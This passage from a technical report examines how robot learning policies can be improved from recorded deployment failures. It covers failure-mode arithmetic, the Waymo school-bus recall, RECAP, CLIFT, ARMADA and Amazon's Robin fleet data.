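| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.37% | 0.087% | 0.37% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.00005% | 0.0087% | 0.037% |

After a week of continuous work at one episode a minute, the robot with ten failure modes almost never fails. In the same week, the robot with 1,000 equal modes fails about 95 times and its engineers make about 95 repairs, but its failure rate falls by only a tenth.

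With equal modes, which are unrealistic, repairs achieve little for a long time, and then the whole list runs out at about the same time. Unequal modes run out far more slowly. After the first 100,000 episodes, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes about ten times as much experience as the last. For one robot running one episode a minute, the first 100,000 episodes take 69 days, the first million nearly two years, and the first ten million 19 years. Each tenfold increase in experience brings about 200 more failures, all from modes not seen before.

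This third robot's failure rate keeps falling for as long as someone can pay for the episodes, so the essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes too far, for this robot, in claiming that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails. The claim would be true in an extreme case that Bishop and Bloomfield mention, in which a system has infinitely many faults, each infinitely rare, so repairs have no effect on the failure rate.

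The evidence for the model comes from software. Bishop and Bloomfield applied it to an experiment with three programs that had 31 distinct faults between them. Most times between failures were longer than the model's worst-case prediction. However, they used the known number of faults, which a developer would have to estimate. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cites research suggesting that software fault rates form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Such rates can span several orders of magnitude, like those of the third robot. In commercial software, too, most of the benefit of preventive repairs tends to come from fixing a fairly small number of frequent defects found early. Robot failure modes may follow the same pattern.

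One failure is seldom enough to fix a learned policy. If each repair needs 20 recordings of the same failure mode, a mode that occurs once in 100,000 episodes takes about two million episodes to repair, or nearly four years for one robot. After a million episodes, the robot with 1,000 equal modes would have failed about 10,000 times, but only three or four modes would have reached 20 recordings, so its failure rate would have barely fallen.

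Bishop and Bloomfield allow for slow diagnosis by multiplying their bound by d, the number of failures that a repair requires. Their formula fits a team that has a one-in-d chance of finding the cause each time a failure mode appears. Such a team will find some causes after only a few failures, while a training method that needs 20 recordings of a mode can't fix any mode before it has all 20.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

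Fixing the failures found in testing can help one system much more than another that fails equally often. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines self-driving cars that meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and are tested for a billion miles. In one case there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the other case there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The testers see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

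Koopman calls this the heavy-tail testing ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a summary of the idea, says that a heavy tail of surprises could make acceptable safety impossible to reach by simply driving, failing and fixing. As with the robots, the ceiling is not absolute. A hundred times more driving would eliminate most of the 100,000 surprises, but that would take 100 billion miles.

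The testers would record about 1,000 surprises in either case, but they could tell the two cases apart by looking for repeats. With 100 kinds of surprise, each kind would appear about ten times on average, so almost every surprise would have a repeat. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of a kind seen only once.

Good-Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this observation into a number. Let f₁ be the number of modes that have appeared exactly once in t episodes. A mode with rate pᵢ appears exactly once with probability of about pᵢt·e^(−pᵢt), so the expected value of f₁ is

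t(p₁e^(−p₁t) + p₂e^(−p₂t) + …)

The sum in brackets is the failure rate that would remain if engineers fixed every mode they had seen. They can therefore estimate that rate as f₁/t without knowing how many modes exist or how common each one is. Dividing f₁ by the number of recorded failures, rather than by t, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new mode.

In 100,000 lifts, the bag robot with 525 failure modes would have 100 drops, and about 52 of the modes would occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next drop will be of a new kind is therefore 52%. If the engineers fixed all of the roughly 69 modes they had seen, the robot's failure rate would fall only from 0.1% to about 0.052%.

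A robot company could make this calculation from its own logs if the policy stayed the same while the data was collected and the failure labels were not too fine. A failure mode that engineers fix after it first appears cannot appear again, and an analyst who gave every failure its own label would always conclude that the next one would be new.

### When one repair removes many modes

The model assumes that each repair fixes only one failure mode, so it may overstate how hard it is to lower the failure rate. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common modes, but they result from only 20 causes, each producing 50 modes. If engineers patch the modes one at a time, the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.90% after 10,000 episodes. If they instead remove each cause the first time it produces a failure, the rate falls to 1% × e^(−5), or about 0.007%.

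The N in the bound is therefore the number of separate repairs a robot needs, which can be much smaller than the number of situations where it fails. Koopman believes that the supply of edge cases is practically infinite, but he is counting situations. A few weaknesses, such as poor judgement of distance, could cause failures in thousands of situations.

Training a neural network on one kind of failure can also reduce others, since all of its behaviour depends on the same parameters. For example, a policy that learns to slow down when a bag starts to swing may drop fewer bags, whether the cause is a worn suction cup, dust or an off-centre grip. Engineers don't need to identify these causes for the training to help. How much a repair typically reduces other kinds of failure matters at least as much as the number of failure modes.

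### More robots and more places

A fleet records rare failures sooner than a single robot does. A hundred robots that each complete an episode every minute get through 100,000 episodes in under 17 hours. In two weeks, they would record 20 examples of a one-in-100,000 failure mode, which would take one robot nearly four years. A large company can therefore collect examples of failures that are too rare for a small trial to study. A one-in-a-billion mode would still take the fleet 19 years to record once, on average.

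When failures arrive faster, more of the delay comes from reviewing them and updating the policy. At a failure rate of 1%, the same fleet would fail 1,440 times a day, and people or software would have to sort through the recordings. If the company then took two weeks to train, test and release a new policy, a one-in-100,000 failure mode would cause about 20 more failures in the meantime.

Robots that all work under the same conditions reveal fewer kinds of failure than their number suggests. For example, a company's policy might initially fail in 1% of episodes at any new site, with half of the failures coming from ten failure modes that occur everywhere and half from ten specific to that site, such as glare from a particular window. If the company installs 100 robots at one site and fixes each mode as soon as it appears, the failure rate there falls close to zero within a day. The failure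 rate at a second site then starts at 0.5%, and it would be the same if the first site had held 1,000 robots.

Bishop and Bloomfield found something similar in field data from Tropico-R, a telephone switch that its makers kept installing at new sites. The average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum, but low values turned up even after extensive use. They link the low values to new installations, where a different configuration or pattern of use may have activated faults that earlier customers never met. Koopman expects the same of robotaxis, because more cars in more cities will encounter more edge cases.

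*How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* applies this reasoning to manipulation. Its author is sceptical of deployment as a source of data because companies reach high success rates by restricting the task, which also limits how many new situations the robots meet. Homes are an exception because they keep producing new situations. The author still predicts that scale will solve the problem, provided that the growing number of robots do varied work and their owners share the data. That is a reasonable conclusion from the arithmetic, since a thousand robots in a thousand kitchens would encounter far more failure modes than a thousand in one warehouse.

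### Repairs that fail

The discussion so far assumes that repairs work, and the best-documented reasons to doubt this come from self-driving cars. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's driverless cars were passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district had documented 19 cases, including five that happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place.

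Waymo filed a recall with the US road safety regulator on 10 December 2025. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, describes cars that stopped or were about to stop for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded back its stop arm. All the affected cars had received new software by the time of the filing. But the school district told School Transportation News, in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, that it had counted 24 violations by mid-January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March.

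The 12 January case shows why it is hard to judge whether a repair has worked. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

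To a bystander, this would have looked like the other violations. But a car that sets off too early by itself may need a different repair from one that follows a wrong answer, which would make them separate failure modes. The software update could have fixed one and left the other. The violation counts don't show whether it did, because they don't include how many times the cars waited correctly for a stopped bus. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. Koopman still has reason to cite the school buses as a warning that training on an edge case may not remove it, since the violations continued despite several months of attention to one specific, well-known problem.

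A repair can also cause new failures. In Bishop and Bloomfield's software experiment, one failure came far sooner than the model predicted because an earlier correction had introduced a new fault. They argue that such faults matter little in the long run because engineers will eventually find them too. That holds if repairs usually do more good than harm. If each repair introduces a new failure mode with probability q, engineers who start with N modes will need N/(1 − q) repairs on average. For 1,000 modes, that is 1,250 repairs when q is 20% and 10,000 when q is 90%.

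Nobody appears to have measured q for robot policies, and it could be higher than for ordinary software. A programmer can often change one line without affecting the rest of a program, whereas retraining a neural network changes parameters that affect everything it does. Testers need 3,000 episodes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a retrained policy fails less than once in 1,000 episodes. At one episode a minute, that takes 50 hours of robot time, and they would have to repeat the test after every update.

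Testing only on situations that caused trouble before saves time, but it can miss other failures. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) discuss this danger in connection with driving simulators. Software testers call it the pesticide paradox: a program debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. A robot policy that passes every test built from past failures could still fail in situations that differ from them only slightly.

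### An improvement curve from a car factory

There are few public records of how a manipulation robot's failure rate has changed over time. One of the clearest comes from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, which uses humanoid robots to fit self-tapping nuts in its car factory. An attempt succeeds only if the nuts on both sides are in place. In its August 2026 results announcement, Xiaomi reported that the success rate had risen from 90.2% to 98%.

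The lower figure dates from early March. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) describes a three-hour trial with a 76-second cycle. That allows about 142 attempts, of which about 14 would have failed. The improvement took four months, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026), and left the robots one percentage point behind human workers. Two tasks that Xiaomi had added more recently, sorting side panels and folding parts bins, had a 90% success rate.

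The failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2%, about a factor of five. Finding and fixing failures may have caused the drop, but Xiaomi was also developing new models during those months, and we can't separate the two effects from these figures. The two figures also fit very different forecasts. If the failure rate kept falling by a factor of five every four months, it would reach 0.1% after another seven or eight months. If it instead fell in inverse proportion to experience, as it does for the robot with unequal modes, and the robots kept working at a constant pace, reaching 0.1% would take about eight more years.

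*How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* uses the same figures to illustrate how slow the last stage of improvement can be, because useful failures become harder to find as a policy improves. A robot making one attempt every 76 seconds around the clock would have failed about 111 times a day in March and 23 times a day in July. At a success rate of 99.9%, it would fail about once a day.

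## What a recorded failure can and cannot teach a policy

A factory robot that fails once a day produces about 30 failure recordings a month. Their value depends on what else they contain and how engineers use them.

### Four kinds of record

Suppose the warehouse robot grips a bag off centre and the bag starts to swing. If the bag drops and an operator marks the episode as failed, the result is a bare failure. The learner receives one mark that applies equally to all of the episode's perhaps 150 decisions, which is not enough to identify whether the grip, the speed of the lift or the worn cup caused the drop.

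If the bag swings but lands in the box, the episode is a near miss. The recording contains the mistake and whatever got the bag into the box anyway, which may have been luck. An operator who marks only outcomes will label the episode a success, and finding it later will require a finer measure, such as how far the bag swung.

An intervention is more informative. A person sees the bag swing, takes over and lowers it gently. The time of the takeover shows roughly when the trouble began, and the person's commands show one way to recover. However, nobody finds out whether the bag would have dropped without the takeover.

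Recovery data starts in a bad state. For example, someone might hang a bag crookedly on the cup, then steer the robot to set the bag down and grip it again. Every command in the recording is worth copying, but the policy may never reach a starting state that a person chose. The part of an intervention after the takeover is also recovery data, and it starts from a state the policy did reach.

### Why copying a failure does harm

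Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), which describes a policy that improves through practice, points out that a robot trained to copy its own past behaviour would keep making the same mistakes. Suppose the warehouse robot grips 10% of bags off centre and drops half of those, so it fails 5% of the time. If it imitated only its failed episodes, it would grip every bag off centre and drop half of them. If it imitated all its episodes in their original proportions, it would still fail 5% of the time. If it imitated only the successes, about 5.3% of its grips would be off centre, and the failure rate would fall to about 2.6%. The failures would help in this last case only because the engineers knew which episodes to leave out.

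A failure also does not show what the robot should have done. One chunk of commands in the fleet study contained 480 numbers, and a dropped bag is evidence against only one setting of those numbers in one situation. The arm might have needed to lift more slowly or grip the bag again, but thousands of other movements would have been worse. To learn which way to change, the policy needs a better attempt from a similar situation. Such attempts are easy to find for a common problem, but there may be none for a failure mode that has appeared only once.

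### A negative example

Training can treat a failure as evidence against the actions that led to it, as Wang and colleagues did with their 16 AgiBot robots. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, RECAP, which Physical Intelligence used to train robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The only label it requires is whether each episode succeeded.

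Every step of an episode earns a reward of −1, except the last, which earns 0 for a success and a large negative number for a failure. RECAP's counterpart to their critic is the value function, a network that learns to predict the total reward from any moment to the end. When success is likely, its prediction V is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. When failure is likely, V is far lower. The advantage of an action is then

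A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

This calculation addresses credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused an outcome. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that picks it up at the wrong angle may struggle to insert it later, even though the mistake was in the grasp.

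Suppose, for example, that V is −100 before the grasp. A straight grasp takes ten steps and leaves V at −85, so its advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5. A crooked grasp also takes ten steps but leaves V at −250, because earlier attempts with crooked grasps often failed. Its advantage is −160. The advantage therefore identifies the crooked grasp as the mistake, even though nothing visibly goes wrong until the insertion.

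During training, the policy imitates both good and bad actions, but it also receives a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the action's advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task. In deployment, it always receives the positive label, so the crooked grasp can stay in the training data without the robot repeating it.

Credit assignment depends on repetition. If crooked grasps fail 30% of the time and straight ones 10%, an engineer would need about 60 attempts with each to detect the difference reliably. A neural network can pool evidence from similar grasps, but a single recording of a failed espresso cannot establish that the grasp angle mattered.

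In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) assign credit differently for a humanoid robot. They trained a vision-language model to score each moment of an episode for progress, quality and safety, and calibrated it with an expert's judgements on 100 pairs of episodes. They then divide each episode into 1.6-second chunks and compare each chunk with others that began in similar-looking situations. A chunk gets a positive label if its score over the following steps is in the top 30%. A mediocre result can therefore count as good if the starting position was difficult, and well-executed parts of a failed episode can serve as positive examples.

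Outcome labels take less effort to supply than demonstrations or corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a 96-robot training run that lasted nearly seven working hours, in which operators supplied only outcome labels.

### A label for a failure detector

A failure can also help a robot recognise trouble, even if it does not teach the robot to avoid it. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, Sirius-Fleet. In the first round of deployment, people watched the robots throughout and took over when necessary. The software labelled the stretch before each takeover as a failure and trained a classifier on those labels. In later rounds, a world model predicted what the next moments would look like, and the system alerted a person if the classifier found signs of failure in the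 predictions.

Training a failure detector requires knowing approximately when the failure happened, but not what the robot should have done instead. The detector does not improve the policy until someone corrects the policy's actions. Sirius-Fleet's reported success rate of over 95% is for robots working with human helpers.

Descriptions of past failures can help a detector too. Gupta and colleagues used a vision-language model to predict collisions by a simulated robot in an office building. When they added a list of the robot's known failure modes to the prompt, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed collisions and false alarms, rose from 67.4 to 77.2 out of 100 in that building and from 40.5 to 50.0 in a different one. A network trained on labelled collisions scored 78.8 in the first building but only 22.4 in the second.

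False alarms matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a detector catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. If the policy fails in half its episodes, 95% of the alarms are real. If it fails in one episode in 1,000, about 50 alarms are false for every one that is real.

### A starting state for a correction

A person who knows where the policy gets into difficulty can provide the missing action. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", uses this idea. Researchers train a policy on demonstrations and let it act. An expert then gives the correct action for each state the policy reached. The researchers add these answers to all the earlier data, train again and repeat the process.

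DAgger addresses compounding errors by training the policy on the situations its own errors lead to. In theory, with a good enough expert, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

People find it hard to give precise commands for an arm they are not steering, so later versions of DAgger let them take control. *REVOLVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over. ThriftyDAgger uses an estimate of risk to limit requests for help, and Fleet-DAgger allocates human attention among many robots.

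In some states, even an expert can do little. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that tips over a cup of marbles it was meant to pour. The paper's software calculates a score for how far each episode has strayed from the demonstrations. If the score gets too high, the robot joins a queue for the next free operator. The arm then returns to its position when the score was last no more than a fifth of its current value, while someone puts the marbles back. The operator then demonstrates the task correctly from there.

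Amin and colleagues think human corrections are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over is disruptive, people correct inconsistently, and a person cannot easily improve subtle qualities such as speed. RECAP still labels every human correction as positive, which assumes that the expert was right.

REVOLVE replaces most of the human corrections with a conventional control program. This saves labour but works only where such a program can already rescue the task. REVOLVE also trains the policy to imitate the commands it issued before the rescue, so the policy can learn the mistake along with the recovery. RECAP reduces this risk by labelling bad actions as bad.

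### A pointer to missing demonstrations

Engineers can also use failures without training on them. Gupta and colleagues applied their grouping method to recordings of their office robot's collisions and found that the robot often hit thin protruding objects, misjudged narrow gaps or failed to recognise blank walls. They then trained the policy on new demonstrations collected in places with those features.

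For this purpose, the label only has to describe the conditions precisely enough for someone to find or recreate them. It need not identify the exact moment of the mistake. But each kind of failure requires new demonstrations, so the method reduces the work of labelling and increases the work of data collection.

### Defects in the recordings

Deployment records often lack the information that these uses require, and each gap has a different remedy.

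A recording of a dropped bag usually doesn't mark the decisive moment, which may have come seconds before the drop. The best general way to find that moment is to use a value function, or chunk-by-chunk scoring as in CLIFT. These methods need many comparable attempts or some expert judgement, and either can still attribute the failure to the wrong action. ARMADA's rewinding rule is simpler, but it measures how unusual an episode looks, not what caused the problem. Its detector missed the start of some subtle errors and raised a false alarm when a robot took unusually long to grasp a mug. Yu and colleagues report that the detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four tasks, but it was 80% for hanging mugs in a separate comparison with other detectors.

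The robot's sensors may also fail to capture the cause of a failure. After training with ARMADA, some failures remained because the policy misjudged a mug's rotation or how deeply the gripper had grasped it. Yu and colleagues conclude that corrections to the robot's behaviour cannot completely remove such failures.

If the worn suction cup looks identical to a new one on camera, the policy receives the same input for both and cannot lift slowly only when the cup is worn. It could lift every bag slowly, but if this added one second per bag and worn cups caused one drop per 50,000 bags, preventing each drop would take nearly 14 extra hours of robot time. A pressure sensor in the suction line would be a better remedy, but the company would have to fit one to every robot and collect new data, because the old recordings contain no pressure readings.

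Sometimes a person or a monitor stops an episode before its outcome is known. Suppose operators interrupt 50 of 1,000 episodes, and the robot would have recovered on its own in 30 of them. If the other 950 succeed, counting every interruption as a failure gives a failure rate of 5%, when the true rate is 2%. A value function trained on those labels would learn to avoid some actions that usually work. Sirius-Fleet's failure labels have the same limitation because they record the risk people perceived.

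Labelling the episode by its final outcome can cause the opposite error. If the operator rescues the task and the episode counts as a success, the mistake seems to have caused only a short delay. The company could avoid both errors by not intervening after a random fifth of the alarms, chosen from situations where a failure would be harmless. In this example, about four of the ten episodes left alone would fail, giving an estimate that 40% of alarms precede real failures, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The company would have accepted about four avoidable failures for a rough estimate, and it could not use this method near people or with anything dangerous.

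Hardware also changes while the records accumulate. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that learning from operation can conceal this drift, because the policy learns to compensate as gripper pads wear down and cameras shift. For example, if a knock shifts a camera so that objects appear five millimetres too far left, new corrections will teach the policy to reach five millimetres further right. Once a technician straightens the camera, the policy will miss to the right. The remedy is to store the calibration, part replacements and maintenance history with each recording, and to repair the machine before training on its failures. This takes regular inspections and may mean discarding recordings of already scarce failures.

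Finally, a recording may come from a policy that the company has since replaced, and the new policy may not make the same mistake or may handle the situation better. RECAP keeps the old data but retrains both the policy and the value function from their original pre-trained versions in each round, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, uses the same kind of restart. Each round therefore requires a full round of fine-tuning on a growing dataset. The value function still reflects a mixture of human behaviour and earlier policies, so it may rate a situation as hopeless when the newest policy can handle it.

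Failure detectors need updating as well. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) kept retraining the final part of a detector after deployment. The retrained detector ranked failures more accurately than a frozen one for every VLA tested on recorded runs of a real robot arm after an unannounced change of task or policy version. It also did better on four of five simulated test suites, although the evidence from the main one was borderline. This retraining needs a continuing supply of outcome labels.

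A human correction often remains useful after the policy that prompted it has been replaced. If someone demonstrates how to regrip a crooked bag, the demonstration is useful whichever policy gripped it crookedly, provided the hardware is the same. This is a good reason to record a correction or a new demonstration for a rare failure while people can still recreate it.

### How much the failures contribute

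Several studies report large improvements from deployment experience, but most started with policies that failed often.

| Study and task | Success before | Success after | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (CLIFT), packing a box | 93% | 100% | 200 attempts |
| Chen and colleagues (CLIFT), inserting a bottle into a carrier | 70% | 98% | 200 attempts |
| Chen and colleagues (CLIFT), passing a plate between hands | 53% | 96% | 200 attempts |
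| Yu and colleagues (ARMADA), average of four tasks | below 74% | 25.9 points higher | two rounds of attempts and corrections |
| Liu and colleagues (REVOLVE), average of four tasks | below 82% | 18.5 points higher | up to 500 attempts per task |
| Gupta and colleagues, simulated navigation | 54% | 82% | 40,000 samples |

The starting success rates for ARMADA and REVOLVE are upper limits. If the reported gains are in percentage points, each starting rate can be at most 100% minus the gain.

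The navigation study most clearly separates the effect of more data from the effect of targeting it. The 40,000 samples collected with the help of the failure modes cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number collected uniformly cut it to 34%. So 12 of the 28 percentage points came from having more data, and the other 16 from targeting the collection. Gupta and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and describe the gain as one in places where the robot had often failed. If they measured the failure rate mainly in those places, the comparison would favour the targeted samples.

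ARMADA's gains came largely from better corrections. Yu and colleagues compared it with Sirius, a 2022 system that requires constant human supervision and weights corrections more heavily in training. ARMADA's success rate rose more than four times as much as Sirius's. Its share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA needed more help at the start. Without rewinding, the policy improved noticeably less. The study did not test a policy given the same amount of additional data from ordinary demonstrations, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

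REVOLVE adds successful episodes and corrected failures to the training data together, so its overall gain cannot be divided between them.

CLIFT comes closest to testing the value of failed episodes. One version kept every attempt and labelled the chunks as good or bad, while the other imitated only the highest-scoring 30% of attempts. The two performed about equally well on the box and bottle tasks, but on the plate task the version that kept everything reached 96%, compared with about 84% for the other. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to learning from failures, and say that most attempts at the hardest task failed.

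The paper's figures suggest a more complicated explanation. The first policy succeeded in 53% of attempts at the plate task, so keeping only the top 30% would have discarded at least 23 successes in the first 100 attempts, as well as the failures. The version that kept everything therefore had more successes to learn from, and it also had more detailed labels. A cleaner test would train two policies on the same successes with the same labelling method, and include the failed episodes in the training data for only one of them.

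The base model matters too. When Chen and colleagues applied CLIFT to π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, its success rate on the plate task rose from 5% to only 30%, with the same number of attempts.

Physical Intelligence's RECAP method combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. Amin and colleagues report that it roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. It also did much better than a more traditional reinforcement learning method trained on the same robot data, so how engineers use the recordings matters as well as how many they have. The company's announcement claims that the success rate for making espresso more than doubled, which would mean it started below 50%.

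Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, was also trained on failed and suboptimal episodes, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles. The company claims in *π0.7* (2026) that this general-purpose model performs a wide range of tasks as well as models fine-tuned for each one. The presence of failures in the training data does not establish how much they contributed to that result.

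A policy good enough to deploy would produce far fewer failures than these experiments had. CLIFT recorded 47 failures in its first 100 attempts at the plate task. A robot with a 99.9% success rate would need about 47,000 attempts to record that many. If it had the bag robot's 525 failure modes, most of those 47 failures would be of modes seen only once.

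## Why failures from deployment cover so little

A large fleet can collect plenty of failures even when its policy seldom fails. How much the policy can learn from them depends on how they differ from one another and from its existing training data.

### Coverage and quantity

Coverage, the share of a policy's future situations that its training data represents, depends more on the data's variety than on its quantity. Suppose a packing robot will handle 1,000 types of bag, all equally common, and one recorded drop is enough to represent a type. A thousand drops of one type of bag cover 0.1% of future situations. A thousand drops in a warehouse that stocks only 50 of the types cover at most 5%. A thousand drops drawn at random from all the types cover about 63%, because some types turn up several times and others not at all.

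Two situations count as the same if training on one prepares the policy for the other, but nobody knows in advance how far that preparation extends, so the distinct situations can't simply be listed. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* estimates the number of possible states instead. The pose of a two-armed robot on a mobile base takes at least 18 numbers to describe, and each object in the scene adds six more for its position and orientation. With ten possible values for each number, a scene with one object has 10²⁴ states and a scene with five objects has 10⁴⁸. The author accepts that only a small part of this space matters in practice, and neural networks can fill many of the gaps between their examples, but robots can't cover the space by visiting every state.

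Coverage also depends on which job the policy will do. Failures from the warehouse with 50 types of bag might cover nearly everything the robot will meet there, but only 5% of what it would meet across the whole company. People disagree about deployment data partly because they have different jobs in mind.

### Three filters on what a fleet records

Companies choose tasks and sites that their robots can already handle. Li, Keipour and colleagues note in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) that some industrial robots need a simplified scene, such as a single rigid object near the middle of a conveyor belt. Others accept only some of the objects and leave the rest to people. Suppose the packing robot's owner sends all glass bottles to human packers, and bottles make up a fifth of the orders. The robot's records can cover at most 80% of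 the whole job, however long it works.

The policy also limits what the data covers, because a recording shows only the outcome of the action the robot took. A robot that always grips a bag in the middle collects no evidence about gripping the corners. Some training methods also keep the policy close to actions already in the data. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy imitates only actions that robots in the fleet have carried out in successful episodes. Wang and colleagues train their critic without using its estimates for actions far outside the data, which would be unreliable. These precautions make sense, but the data will include a better grip only if a person demonstrates it or random variation in the policy's output produces it.

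Operating limits remove more of the hard cases. Engineers in aerospace and self-driving specify the conditions under which a system may operate, known as its operational design domain. *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026) applies the idea to robots, with conditions that include the range of products, the lighting, and whether people share the space. If a robot stops whenever someone comes close, its log contains many stops but no examples of the failures that might have followed. The limit is meant to prevent those failures, but it also leaves the fleet with the fewest records from the conditions that worried its engineers most.

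### What Amazon's package robots recorded

The effect of these filters is easiest to see in Robin, a fleet of Amazon robot arms that Li and colleagues described in 2023. Each used eight suction cups to lift packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and put them on small mobile robots. The fleet handled up to five million packages a day.

Robin chose each pick in several steps, rather than using a policy that turned images directly into commands. A vision system outlined the packages, and other software proposed many possible picks, each with a position, an angle and a set of active cups. A learned model then estimated each pick's chance of success from features such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of active cups. The robot ranked the picks partly by this estimate and carried out the highest-ranked one that passed checks for reach and collisions.

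The system filtered its own data in several ways. Its older rules kept picks close to the centres of packages. If no pick passed the checks, the robot attempted nothing and the belt brought the next pile, so the log has no evidence of whether any of the rejected picks would have worked. The robot also took easy packages first, which uncovered the difficult ones and made them easier to lift. This was good for the warehouse, but the robot seldom attempted a package in its most difficult position as a result.

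Failures were too rare for a random sample of picks to make a balanced training set, so the engineers oversampled them. Their main training set had 59,646 failures in about 395,000 picks, or 15%. In a separate test set of picks near package centres, the failure rate was 5.6%. At that rate, the fleet would produce 59,646 failures in about 1.1 million picks, or roughly five hours at full pace. Amazon therefore had plenty of failures, but the ones in this set all came from picks as close to the centre as the robot could manage.

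To find out how much this mattered, the engineers replaced about 41,000 of the 395,000 picks with others placed anywhere on the package. They compared the resulting models by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful pick higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because a model that always predicted success would have been right 94% of the time.

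| Training data | Number of picks | AUC on picks near the centre | AUC on picks anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older picks, all near the centre | 230,000 | 0.725 | 0.807 |
| Recent picks, all near the centre | 395,000 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Recent picks, about a tenth placed anywhere | 395,000 | 0.758 | 0.848 |

The two larger sets contain the same number of picks, so the difference in results comes from which picks they contain. On picks placed anywhere, replacing a tenth of the data raised the AUC from 0.802 to 0.848, which means the model put 23% fewer pairs in the wrong order. On picks near the centre, it did about as well as before.

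The recent set of centre picks had 165,000 more picks than the older one, yet the model trained on it did no better on picks placed anywhere. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets also came from different periods. Li and colleagues conclude that more recent data improves the model, but in this comparison the improvement appears only for picks near the centre.

Varying the position of the picks could not help with failures whose causes the data did not show. The engineers examined the failures and found that a sizeable portion came from factors missing from the model's features, such as worn suction cups. They believe this portion is larger when the robot always picks near the centre. That is plausible, because such a robot has fewer failures caused by a bad position, so worn cups account for a larger share of its failures. This larger share would also explain why all the models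 scored lower on picks near the centre.

A million more failures recorded in the same way would have had the same gap. Li and colleagues planned to use the model to monitor the fleet's hardware instead. For example, if one arm fails much more often than the model predicts, a technician could check its cups.

### The price of trying other picks

Amazon also measured how many extra failures result from widening coverage on working robots. In a test across the fleet, robots made about 1.16 million picks with each of six methods. With hand-written rules that ranked unobstructed packages first and then higher ones, picks near the centre failed 89,378 times. When the software placed picks at random, though still more often near the centre, 109,193 failed. Random placement therefore added about 19,800 failures, or 17 for every 1,000 picks.

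Random placement caused fewer extra failures when the robots ranked packages directly by the learned estimates. They had 79,820 failures with random placement and 72,789 with picks near the centre, a difference of about 7,000. Random placement with the learned ranking even caused fewer failures than centre picks with the hand-written rules. However, some of this reduction came from less exploration. The ranking steered robots away from picks that the model expected to fail, so they tested fewer of its doubtful predictions.

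These figures allow a rough estimate of how many extra failures it took to build the improved training set, which included 6,673 failures from randomly placed picks. At the failure rate in the fleet test, robots using the hand-written rules would need about 71,000 such picks to produce that many failures. They would fail about 1,200 more times than if they had made the same number of picks near the centre. This is a modest number for a fleet that handles millions of packages a day, although some failures would be far more serious than others.

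The estimate is rough because the failure rates differ greatly between tests. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 98% in production, 95% to 96% in a check of about 180,000 picks, and 91% to 94% in the fleet test. Only comparisons within one test are safe. The results of the 180,000-pick check also contain an arithmetic error. The counts for the learned ranking are 87,700 successes and 3,427 failures, which add up to 1,000 more than the stated total of 90,127 picks. The stated success rate of 96.2% fits 86,700 successes.

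### Does a reliable robot see anything new?

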